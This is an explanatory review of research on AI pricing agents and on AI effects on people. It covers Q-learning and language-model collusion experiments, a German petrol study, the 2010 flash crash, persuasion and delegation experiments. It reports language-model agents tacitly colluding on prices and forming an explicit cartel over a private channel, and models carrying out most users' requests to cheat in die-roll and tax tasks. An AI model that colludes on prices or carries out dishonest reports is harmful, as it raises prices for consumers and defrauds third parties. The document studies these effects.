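Sellers' agents can keep prices high without any agreement between their owners, and agents that react to one another can make prices swing violently. Many experiments have produced high prices this way, and a study of German petrol stations suggests that this has also happened in a real market. The evidence on violent swings comes mainly from financial markets, where researchers disagree about how often interaction between programs causes them.

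### When a high price can last

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without explicitly agreeing to do so. Whether they can do this depends on how much each seller would gain by undercutting the others and how much it would lose afterwards.

Suppose n sellers make the same product at the same cost, and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If all the sellers charge the monopoly price, they split the monopoly profit M, and each earns M/n per period. A seller that undercuts the rest by a cent wins nearly all the customers and earns almost M, but only for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, so no seller makes a profit again. Economists call this response a grim trigger.

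The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period. If δ is 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents now. Keeping the high price for ever is worth (M/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals M/(n(1 − δ)). It is at least as good as undercutting when

M/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ M, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, three need 0.667 and eight need 0.875. Collusion is harder to sustain in a larger group because each seller has a smaller share to lose and more customers to win by undercutting the others.

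Frequent price changes make the condition easy to meet. A seller that discounts future profit at 10% a year and changes its price once a year has a δ of 1/1.1, or 0.909, which meets the condition for up to 11 sellers. If it changes its price every day, its δ per day is 0.99974, which meets the condition for up to about 3,800, because undercutting brings only one day of extra profit instead of a year's worth. This assumes that rivals notice the undercutting at once, and daily repricing makes no difference if a seller can hide its discounts for a year.

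In theory, collusion should break down if all the sellers know which round is the last. They have no future profit to protect in that round, so they all undercut. Keeping prices high in the round before then earns no reward, so they undercut there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Real markets seldom have an end date that everyone knows, but a laboratory game may.

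The condition shows only that a high price can last once sellers have reached it. Charging the competitive price is also stable, whatever the discount factor. The formula doesn't predict which of the two prices a group of programs will settle on, so researchers have had to find out by experiment.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Both used Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each situation. There were 15 possible prices, and a situation consisted of the two prices in the previous period. This gave 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 entries in the table. After each period, a program updated one entry:

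new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit just earned + δ × best entry in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one result can move an estimate. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly often chose the price with the highest estimate.

The two products were similar but not identical, so a cheaper seller didn't win every customer. With a cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The programs eventually earned profits 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

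A high price could also be a mistake that neither program had learned to correct. Most economists count it as collusion only if sellers keep it up because a cut would bring punishment, so Calvano and colleagues checked whether that was the reason. They first reduced δ, the weight the programs gave to future profits, from 0.95 to 0.35. In this market, a grim trigger, which punishes a price cut forever, can sustain high prices only if δ is at least about 0.40. The profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and rounding prices to the 15 permitted values could account for about 12 of those 16 points. Programs without a memory, which cannot punish, also made only modest gains. Without being programmed to do so, the normal programs had learned to answer a price cut with temporary cuts of their own and then return gradually to the old price.

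Collusion weakened with more sellers but remained substantial with three or four. These results held across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of experimentation, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one setting. It doesn't follow that they hold for other kinds of program.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened after pricing software spread among the stations in 2017. Two of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarise the method and results in an article with the same title.

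No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the team looked for sudden changes in four measures of each station's behaviour: how often it changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

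Adopters might have differed from other stations in ways that also affected their profits, such as having better managers. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy for whether its headquarters was promoting it. Promotion by headquarters affects whether a station adopts but should have little to do with that station's own circumstances. Using this method, the team estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%.

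The software's effect on margins was much stronger at stations with local competitors than at those without. If it had raised margins only by predicting demand better, both should have benefited equally. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted the software than where none had. An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), found no change in two-station markets when only one station adopted it. Where both did, margins began to rise only about a year later, which would fit programs that needed time to learn. Stations in fully automated markets also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but not a price rise.

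This is the best evidence that algorithmic collusion has occurred outside the laboratory, but it is indirect, because the team inferred both adoption and collusion from prices. The estimates also changed between versions. In the 2021 draft, estimated adoption was 30% of stations and the average rise in margins was 9%. The 28% that Hammond and colleagues cite for markets with two competitors comes from an even earlier draft. No one outside the industry knows whether competing stations had bought the same product. If they had, the supplier might have been coordinating them, deliberately or not, which would be a different problem from separate programs learning to collude.

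### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need to learn pricing from scratch. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. The researchers told each agent its costs, but not how demand worked, and instructed it to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion, retaliation or that the competitor was a computer.

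The experiment compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. One included a reminder not to undermine profitability, and the other a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Under each set, the agents stated in 20 out of 20 tests that a lower price sells more, so the difference came from what the wording emphasised, not from new information.

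The agents' notes suggest that prices stayed up because the agents were avoiding a price war. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's explanation of its behaviour can be wrong, so Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. The agent set substantially higher prices than before. Agents also tended to follow a rival's price cuts and rises, though this response faded over several periods.

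In February 2026 the team repeated the test with the newer GPT-5.2, using the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The average profit was about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. GPT-5.2 colluded less completely than GPT-4 had, although it is far more capable.

Agents can collude even when they don't set prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of each of several goods to produce divided the market among themselves.

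Anthropic ran a pricing game in 2026 with between three and eight agents, each with a wholesale cost of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Because the agents communicated, this was an ordinary cartel rather than tacit collusion. The condition for sustaining it is also easy to meet, since a discount factor of 0.875 is enough even for eight sellers.

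When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but does not report the prices or the number of runs. Sellers with identical products and costs would also charge identical prices under perfect competition, at or near 10. Customers would benefit from matching at 10 but not at 20, so the result without a channel is weak evidence of collusion until the prices are known.

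### Slow learners, simple markets and unlike competitors

The Q-learning programs took an average of about 850,000 periods to settle under a typical setting, which is 2,300 years at one price a day and more than a year and a half at one a minute. No company would wait that long, and competitors could exploit a program that was still experimenting. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices began to rise much earlier. Language models weaken the objection further, since 300 periods were enough for them, or ten months at one price a day.

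The simulated markets were also very simple, with two sellers, steady demand and no new entrants. Fish and colleagues got similar results when demand varied at random and when one seller's product was better, but these changes make the simulation only slightly more realistic.

Identical products make a harder test, because the cheapest seller takes every customer. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), seven standard learning programs competed in every combination for ten million periods. Of the 21 pairings that didn't involve a method called UCB, 20 ended at or near the competitive price. When two UCB programs competed, prices stayed close to the highest allowed. Learning programs therefore don't generally produce high prices.

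Language models kept prices high in this market or drove them down, depending on how they were used. Bichler and colleagues tested two main setups. In the first, the model set a price every period after reading the raw history, including its rival's prices. Two such agents kept prices high. In the second, the model read a summary of its own results every 25 periods and gave a probability for each possible price. A program then drew prices from those probabilities until the next update. Two such agents soon drove prices down to the competitive level.

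To find out which difference mattered, the team returned to a market with differing products and changed one feature at a time. Prices stayed high when the team asked the agents for probabilities instead of a single price. They fell most when it hid the rival's price or summarised the history. Each version had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But the effects fit the theory, since a seller that can't see its rivals' prices can't easily punish a price cut.

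Real competitors also differ from one another. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers one feature at a time, mostly using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long horizon and "myopic" agents to do so over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
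| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed, though they took longer to settle. Three sellers reached higher prices than two, contrary to the usual theory, and also took longer to settle. With five sellers, collusion never took hold. The condition δ ≥ 1 − 1/n puts the threshold for five sellers at 0.8, which a patient seller should easily meet. The sellers probably failed to find a high price and come to trust that the others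 would keep to it, a step the formula leaves out.

The German results fit this, since margins rose most where every station had adopted. But agents that differ can still keep prices high. When Fish and colleagues gave two competing agents different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a simple rule that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after no sale. The model copied the rule's price, so they split the customers and both counted a sale each time. The rule therefore kept raising its price, and both reached the highest allowed price by period 21.

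Sellers have a reason to use language models even when there is nobody to collude with. An agent used in the second way, which drove prices down when two such agents met, earned 71–72% of all profits against four standard learning programs by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. But one program that used its rival's prices to calculate what every possible price would have earned made 71% of the profits against a language model, by pricing slightly below the model's high price.

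Collusion is most likely among a few similar sellers that can see one another's prices and respond quickly, such as petrol stations in a small town. It is less likely in an online marketplace with hundreds of sellers, secret discounts and several kinds of pricing software.

### When reactions overshoot

High prices can still fluctuate. In about 36% of the sessions that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the programs ended in a repeating cycle of prices. Bichler and colleagues also saw language models set a high price, let a rival follow just below it, and then briefly cut their own price to win customers. These fluctuations stayed within limits, but others can grow.

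Suppose that each price gap between two suppliers leads to a gap in the opposite direction that is k times as large. If the first gap is $10 and k is 0.8, the gaps are 10, −8, 6.4, −5.1 and so on, and after ten rounds only about $1 is left. If k is 1.2, the gaps are 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3 and so on, and after ten rounds the gap is about $62. The gap shrinks when k is below 1, grows when k is above 1, and stays the same size when k is exactly 1.

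Shopping agents could produce such a loop. Suppose 1,000 of them each choose every hour between two suppliers that raise their prices when they are busy. For each dollar of difference in price, the cheaper supplier gets 40 more customers than the other in the next hour, and each extra customer raises its price by 2 cents relative to the other's. Then k is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8. If supplier A is $10 more expensive now, B gets 400 more customers than A in the next hour and becomes $8 more expensive than A. The gap soon shrinks to almost nothing.

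Now suppose the agents pay closer attention to price, so that each dollar moves 60 customers instead of 40 and k is 1.2. After four hours, all 1,000 agents are going to the same supplier, and from then on they all switch to the other one every hour. The price gap stops growing at $20 only because there are no more customers to move. Each agent is looking for the lower price, as its owner wants.

This result depends heavily on all the agents deciding at the same time. If a random half of them reconsider each hour and the rest stay where they are, a $10 gap shrinks to $1 in the opposite direction, then to 10 cents, even though the agents are just as sensitive to price. Agents that share a model and check prices on the same schedule lose this stabilising effect.

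The example leaves out everything that might calm a real market, such as suppliers that hold stock or refuse to change prices every hour. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a similar danger in an imagined electricity market, where trading agents might herd and make prices volatile. They might also collude tacitly. Both dangers come from agents reacting quickly to prices that everyone can see.

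### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the two federal market regulators explained the fall and rebound in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2.32 p.m., a large investment firm began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid large holdings, were among the first to buy, but they soon began to resell the contracts, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

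This trading misled the selling program. If 1,000 contracts change hands once, the program aims to sell 90. If the same 1,000 contracts change hands ten times, volume is 10,000 and the program aims to sell 900, although nobody new wants to buy. The futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. An automatic rule at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices steadied and began to recover. (A later section covers such circuit breakers.)

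The trouble had already spread to individual shares. Many automated traders had stopped trading when prices moved too far, leaving almost no buyers for some shares. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier, some at a penny or less. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined records of individual futures trades on the day of the crash and the three days before it. It found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, which suggests that their programs had not malfunctioned. The same pattern had been harmless earlier in the week, but during the crash it helped to pass a large sale repeatedly from one trader to another.

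The loop resembled the two booksellers' spiral more than the swings between suppliers, because each step pushed the price the same way. The selling program was also badly designed, and a limit on price would have slowed it. The crash is therefore good evidence that interaction can greatly enlarge one firm's mistake, but weaker evidence that well-designed programs would crash a market by themselves.

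### Price jumps too fast for people

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues looked for much smaller and faster events in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). They counted a crash or spike whenever a share price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within a second and a half. They found 18,520 of these in American share prices between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day across the market.

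The shortest events ended before a person could have reacted. Johnson and colleagues proposed that on this scale of milliseconds only machines take part in the market, and their behaviour is correlated because many programs crowd into a few similar strategies and act at the same moment.

Others found simpler causes. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blamed market rules and the splitting of trade among many exchanges. They particularly blamed a type of order that an exchange can carry out without checking for better prices elsewhere. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the events they studied. An order too big for the offers available uses up one offer after another, moving the price many times in one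 direction without any other program responding.

The count is undisputed, but it is weak evidence of how often programs trigger one another. Up to 40% of events might still involve interaction. Even where a single order caused the event, other programs may have left too few offers in place to absorb it.

### How buying agents choose

Most of the pricing experiments assume that customers compare prices. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which language-model agents shop for users and other agents sell for businesses. A buying agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them and decides whom to pay.

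The best models got customers close to the greatest possible benefit when the search tool gave ideal results, but they did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did.

If real shopping agents behaved like this, a seller would gain less by cutting its price and more by answering first. Prices could then stay high without any collusion, because undercutting would win few customers. The same habit would weaken the loop between the two suppliers, since agents that ignore small price differences wouldn't all switch at once in response to them. But they might instead crowd around the seller with the fastest server. These findings come from 2025 models in an artificial market, and developers could probably reduce the preference for first offers by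 making an agent wait and compare.

### What live markets show so far

Companies have begun to let language models influence real prices. Fish and colleagues give Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as examples. They also cite *The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which found that companies that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others did. That result covers AI pricing in general, not just language models. Markups could have grown faster because of better forecasts, charging different customers different prices or weaker competition.

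Keppo and colleagues consider language-model pricing too recent for there to be enough public data for a large study. Even the German researchers, who had a record of every price change, had to guess which stations used pricing software. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities survey petrol retailers to find out which ones use pricing software and who supplies it. Researchers could then compare towns where rival stations share a software supplier with towns where they don't.

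## Do agents change how people behave?

Randomised experiments show clearly that a few minutes with an AI system can change what a person says, believes or is willing to ask for. Some evidence suggests that these changes spread to people who had no contact with the system, but only in small groups and over short periods. Evidence of lasting change in a whole society is much weaker. Most of the experiments used chatbots, simple bots or driving aids, so they are better evidence of how people respond to machines in general than of how a population of agents would change people.

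### The loop between choices and training

*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) studies how people and AI change each other, mainly through recommenders, which are programs that suggest posts, products or routes. The platform records which suggestions people choose, and developers retrain the recommender on those records. The new suggestions then influence what people choose next. Librarians and advertisers also influence people's choices, but a recommender can reach millions of people at once, and developers can retrain it quickly with little human oversight.

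Suppose a video site offers only sport and music, and 60% of viewing is sport. The odds of sport are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of that number, called the log-odds, is 0.405. In each round, the recommender multiplies the log-odds by a constant k, and people watch whatever it shows them:

new log-odds = k × old log-odds

If k is 1.5, the log-odds rise to 0.608, or a share of about 65%. If k is 0.5, they fall to 0.203, or about 55%.

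| Round | Share of sport if k = 1.5 | Share of sport if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 65% | 55% |
| 2 | 71% | 53% |
| 3 | 80% | 51% |
| 5 | 96% | 50% |

When k is above 1, the recommender widens any existing lead. Even a lead of 51% to 49% would grow to 91% to 9% in ten rounds, so if music had gained that lead by chance, it would end up with 91% of viewing. When k is below 1, viewing moves towards an even split, even if people really prefer sport.

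Real viewers don't watch everything a site suggests. If they give equal weight to the suggestions and their original taste, the new log-odds are 0.5 × 0.405 plus 0.5 × k × the old log-odds. With k at 1.5, sport levels off at 69%. The share levels off whenever k times the weight on suggestions is below 1 (here it is 0.75). If viewers gave the suggestions a weight of 0.8, the product would be 1.2 and sport would take over completely.

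Outsiders seldom know either number for a real platform. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that the available data usually show what people chose, but not what the recommender had just suggested or how often the company retrains it. Most work on the complete loop therefore relies on mathematical models and simulations. In one simulation they describe, a program sent police officers each day to the districts where it predicted the most crime, and the crimes they found there were used to make the next prediction. The program kept sending officers back to the same districts, until the pattern of crime in its data no longer resembled the historical record. Its designers then weakened the loop with a fairly small change, giving less weight to crimes that officers had found because the program sent them there.

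A loop can also affect individuals and the whole population in opposite ways. Suppose ten readers each buy two books that none of the others buy, 20 titles in all. A shop starts to recommend its five bestsellers, and each reader buys four of those instead. Each reader now buys twice as many titles, but the group as a whole buys at most five. Pedreschi and colleagues report that recommenders based on what similar customers bought may increase the variety each person buys while reducing the variety across all customers.

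Navigation services can cause a similar problem when they recommend a route that makes sense for each driver until too many others take it. In 2017 they sent drivers off congested highways and through the small town of Leonia, New Jersey, where traffic became so heavy that residents could not get out of their driveways.

### One person, a group and a society

Researchers can test whether AI affects individuals by randomly giving some people access to it and comparing them with the rest. To test whether the effect spreads, they need several separate groups and must measure people who never interacted with the AI themselves. Lasting change in a society is even harder to establish because it takes years of observation and a believable estimate of what would have happened without AI.

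An effect at one of these levels doesn't guarantee an effect at the next. A chatbot could change a thousand people's opinions for an afternoon without their friends noticing. A new habit could spread widely and then disappear, as seems to have happened with at least one word that chatbots favour.

### Cooperation with other people

*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) describes 230 sessions of a colouring game with 4,000 people recruited online. Each session had a network of 20 positions. Each player chose green, orange or purple and could see only their direct neighbours' colours. Everyone earned more if the whole network quickly got to a point where no neighbours had the same colour.

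Players can get stuck even when each of them plays sensibly. Suppose Ada is green and her neighbours are green, orange and purple. She will clash with one of them whatever she picks. If her green neighbour is in the same position, neither can remove the clash alone, and somebody has to make a move that looks pointless or even harmful.

In some sessions, the researchers replaced three of the people with bots. The bots normally chose the colour that caused the fewest clashes, but some versions picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers also varied whether the bots had many neighbours, few neighbours or a random position. Groups whose bots had many neighbours and picked at random 10% of the time had a median solving time of 103 seconds, compared with 232 seconds for all-human groups. They solved 17 of 20 games within the five-minute limit, while the all-human groups solved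 20 of 30.

The other eight bot designs made no significant difference. In nine independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as the successful design's (P = 0.015) about 13% of the time. But Shirado and Christakis then ran matched games with another 340 people, who knew that some players were bots, and these groups were about as fast, which makes a fluke less likely.

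This experiment also provides some of the best evidence that an effect can spread. The successful bots reduced the number of stuck clashes between people not connected to any bot. Bots that never acted randomly made the people around them more rigid, which left more of them stuck. Bots with 30% randomness unsettled the whole network.

Bots can also spread selfishness. *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI* (Christakis, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,024 people in 64 groups could contribute to something that benefited everyone. More than 60% contributed at first. A few bots that contributed nothing eventually drove the people in their groups to stop contributing, while cooperative bots made people more generous. This account includes no effect sizes.

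Driving aids can change how people treat each other, even though they do not act as members of a group. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 300 people in 150 pairs steered small robot cars over the internet. In each of ten rounds, the two cars approached each other on a single-lane road, and each driver earned more by arriving sooner. Driving off the road to let the other car pass cut a driver's speed by 75%.

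Suppose that a driver with a clear road earns 3 points, a driver who swerves earns 2, and both earn nothing if they crash. A pair that takes turns giving way earns a total of 5 points per round, compared with 4 if both swerve. In the experiment, some cars had autobraking, which stopped the car near an obstacle and left the driver to decide what to do next. Others had autosteering, which swerved automatically at the last moment. With autosteering, two drivers in the example who both go straight earn at least 2 points each instead of nothing, so neither gains by giving way.

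Half the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you". The table gives the share of rounds in which drivers were taking turns.

| Driving aid | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Autobraking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Autosteering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, autobraking also made drivers more willing to let the other car pass. One driver gave way to the other in 48.6% of rounds with autobraking, 34.6% with no aid and 4.7% with autosteering.

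Changed incentives explain much of the effect of autosteering, since drivers no longer needed each other's cooperation. They explain less of what happened when cars had both aids. In that case, automatic braking and slowing made going straight worse for drivers than swerving, so taking turns would again have given the best results. But drivers with messages still took turns much less often than those with no aid.

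How much the drivers lost is also debatable. Autosteering reduced crashes, and when messages were available it raised earnings from about 56 to 65 cents a round. But people were more satisfied with partners who gave way, however much they themselves earned.

In a further test, 15 pairs drove five rounds with autosteering and then five without it. Once the aid was off, they did not give way significantly more often than Shirado and colleagues would have expected had it stayed on. This is weak evidence of a lasting change, because the sample was small and each driver kept the same partner, with whom they had never formed a habit of taking turns. They might have behaved differently with a stranger.

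In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) later tested 120 pairs of people using either physical robot cars or virtual ones. Physical cars encouraged people to communicate and take turns, but autosteering made them more self-centred, and its effect was stronger.

### Asking a machine to cheat

People may behave differently when they can leave the details to a machine. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten die rolls that only they could see. Each roll earned them the number they reported in cents, from 1 to 6.

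About 95% of the people who reported their own die rolls were honest. Others had to delegate the reports to a machine, using a method the researchers assigned at random. About 75% were honest when they had to specify what the machine should report for each possible roll, about 50% when they trained it by choosing one of three sets of example reports, and about 15% when they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

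Köbis and colleagues think vague methods make cheating easier because people can get a dishonest result without spelling it out. Someone who turns the dial towards profit never has to write "report a six when you see a two". Classifying a dial setting as dishonest takes more interpretation than spotting a false report, but the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead. They also held in a second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate and about half of those offered a machine delegated to it.

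The results were quite different when 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About 25% asked for some cheating, and instructions for machines and for people did not differ significantly. In a similar experiment on tax reporting, where the tax went to the Red Cross, people told machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%. The method of delegation therefore seems to matter much more than whether the agent is a machine. However, nobody in these experiments used a dial to instruct a human agent, so it is unclear whether that vague method would encourage as much cheating when the agent is a person.

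Delegating to AI agents could lead to more dishonest acts even if people didn't request them more often. Human agents fully carried out only about 25–40% of the instructions to cheat, although refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by late 2026, and newer ones may refuse more often or less often. Adding an explicit ban on false reports to the user's instructions reduced cheating more than general reminders about honesty did.

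These effects are on what individuals do through a particular interface, and are not evidence that people become less honest in the rest of their lives. Afterwards, 74% of the people who wrote instructions said they would prefer to do the task themselves next time. This preference might limit delegation, unless people have lost the skills they need or competitors are delegating everything.

### Words that people pick up

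Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", far more often than people did. Researchers can use these words to trace influence from machines to people, provided they can tell whether a person or a chatbot chose them. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news writing from 2020–2021 with that from 2023–2024. The words that AI favoured became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average rise of 15.1%, while comparison words fell by 4.5%. But journalists may have pasted in sentences from a chatbot, so the result doesn't show that anyone's own vocabulary changed.

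Speech is better evidence. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly told to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When people then described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17%. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and the figures were still 58% and 23%.

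The synonym each person encountered was random, so the chatbot clearly caused the difference. But people also copy words from human partners, and the experiment did not compare chatbots with humans. A chatbot's influence may be unusual mainly in its reach, since one model can repeat the same preferences to hundreds of millions of people.

Yakura and colleagues looked for an effect outside the laboratory by analysing 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had identified as spontaneous conversation. To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, they used a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other words whose combined frequency had closely followed that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. It was 9% above the estimate in a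 sample covering all subjects and 7% below it in sports podcasts.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it across all subjects. Other favoured words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common.

The fall began at about the time OpenAI released a newer model for free and many people learned to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing. If people avoided the word for that reason, they weakened the loop by noticing it, which would fit Jedlička's expectation that people react to what AI does to them. The timing alone can't show whether this or a change in the chatbot's writing caused the fall.

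A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), had less clear results. It compared 22.1 million words from unscripted science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Use of 20 words that AI uses unusually often rose by roughly 23% on average, while use of their synonyms barely changed. But only five of the 20 rose significantly, and "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly. "Delve" rose by 47%, from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, but the word was too rare for the rise to be statistically significant. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change or the words were already becoming fashionable.

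The podcast studies show a change in a population, but they can't show whether it spread from person to person. A speaker might have picked up "showcase" from another speaker, from a chatbot, or from an article that a chatbot wrote.

AI could also make people's writing and ideas more alike. Pedreschi and colleagues note that language models may reduce the variety of language, and that models lose variety when developers train them further on model-written text. This evidence is about machine output, and people who write with AI may reject or rework much of what it offers. An experiment would have to compare collections of texts written with and without AI help, because each text could be good and original by itself while the collection became more uniform.

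### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could change political opinions more effectively than skilled people could. The four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the three experiments about opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

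| Persuader | Rise in agreement, compared with control |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

The human debaters helped to choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but it did not significantly improve their results.

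The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to similar speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims generally changed more minds, but the number of claims is probably not the whole explanation, because the coached debaters matched the limited AI with only about five.

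People were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. The AI could leave people better informed if its claims were true, but accuracy varied widely between models.

In the fourth experiment, the AI also persuaded people to give away money. Each person could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. This ability could help good causes, and small charities that can't afford canvassers might gain the most, but fraudsters could use it too.

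Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among the 2,782 people who rated their opinions again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

An effect of 1.9 points could matter in a close election, and repeated conversations might maintain or strengthen it. But the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation with a stranger, and a campaign would struggle to hold most voters' attention for 14 minutes. The experiments compared only participants' opinions, so they do not show whether participants later persuaded anyone else.

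### The missing comparison group

Outside the laboratory, people who don't use a system usually know people who do. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) identifies this as a general difficulty in studying people and AI on the same platform. Suppose a social network gives half its users a new feed, and those users each post 10 more political messages a month. Their friends in the other half see these messages and post 4 more themselves. Comparing the halves would show a difference of 6, although the feed raised posting by 10 in one half and 4 in the other. If everyone had the feed, the effect could be even larger.

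The error can also make the effect look too large. If a new recommender moves ten customers from each untreated shop to a treated one, the treated shops end up with 20 more customers each than the untreated shops. A researcher who compared the two groups might expect a large gain from giving the recommender to every shop, although it only moved customers between shops.

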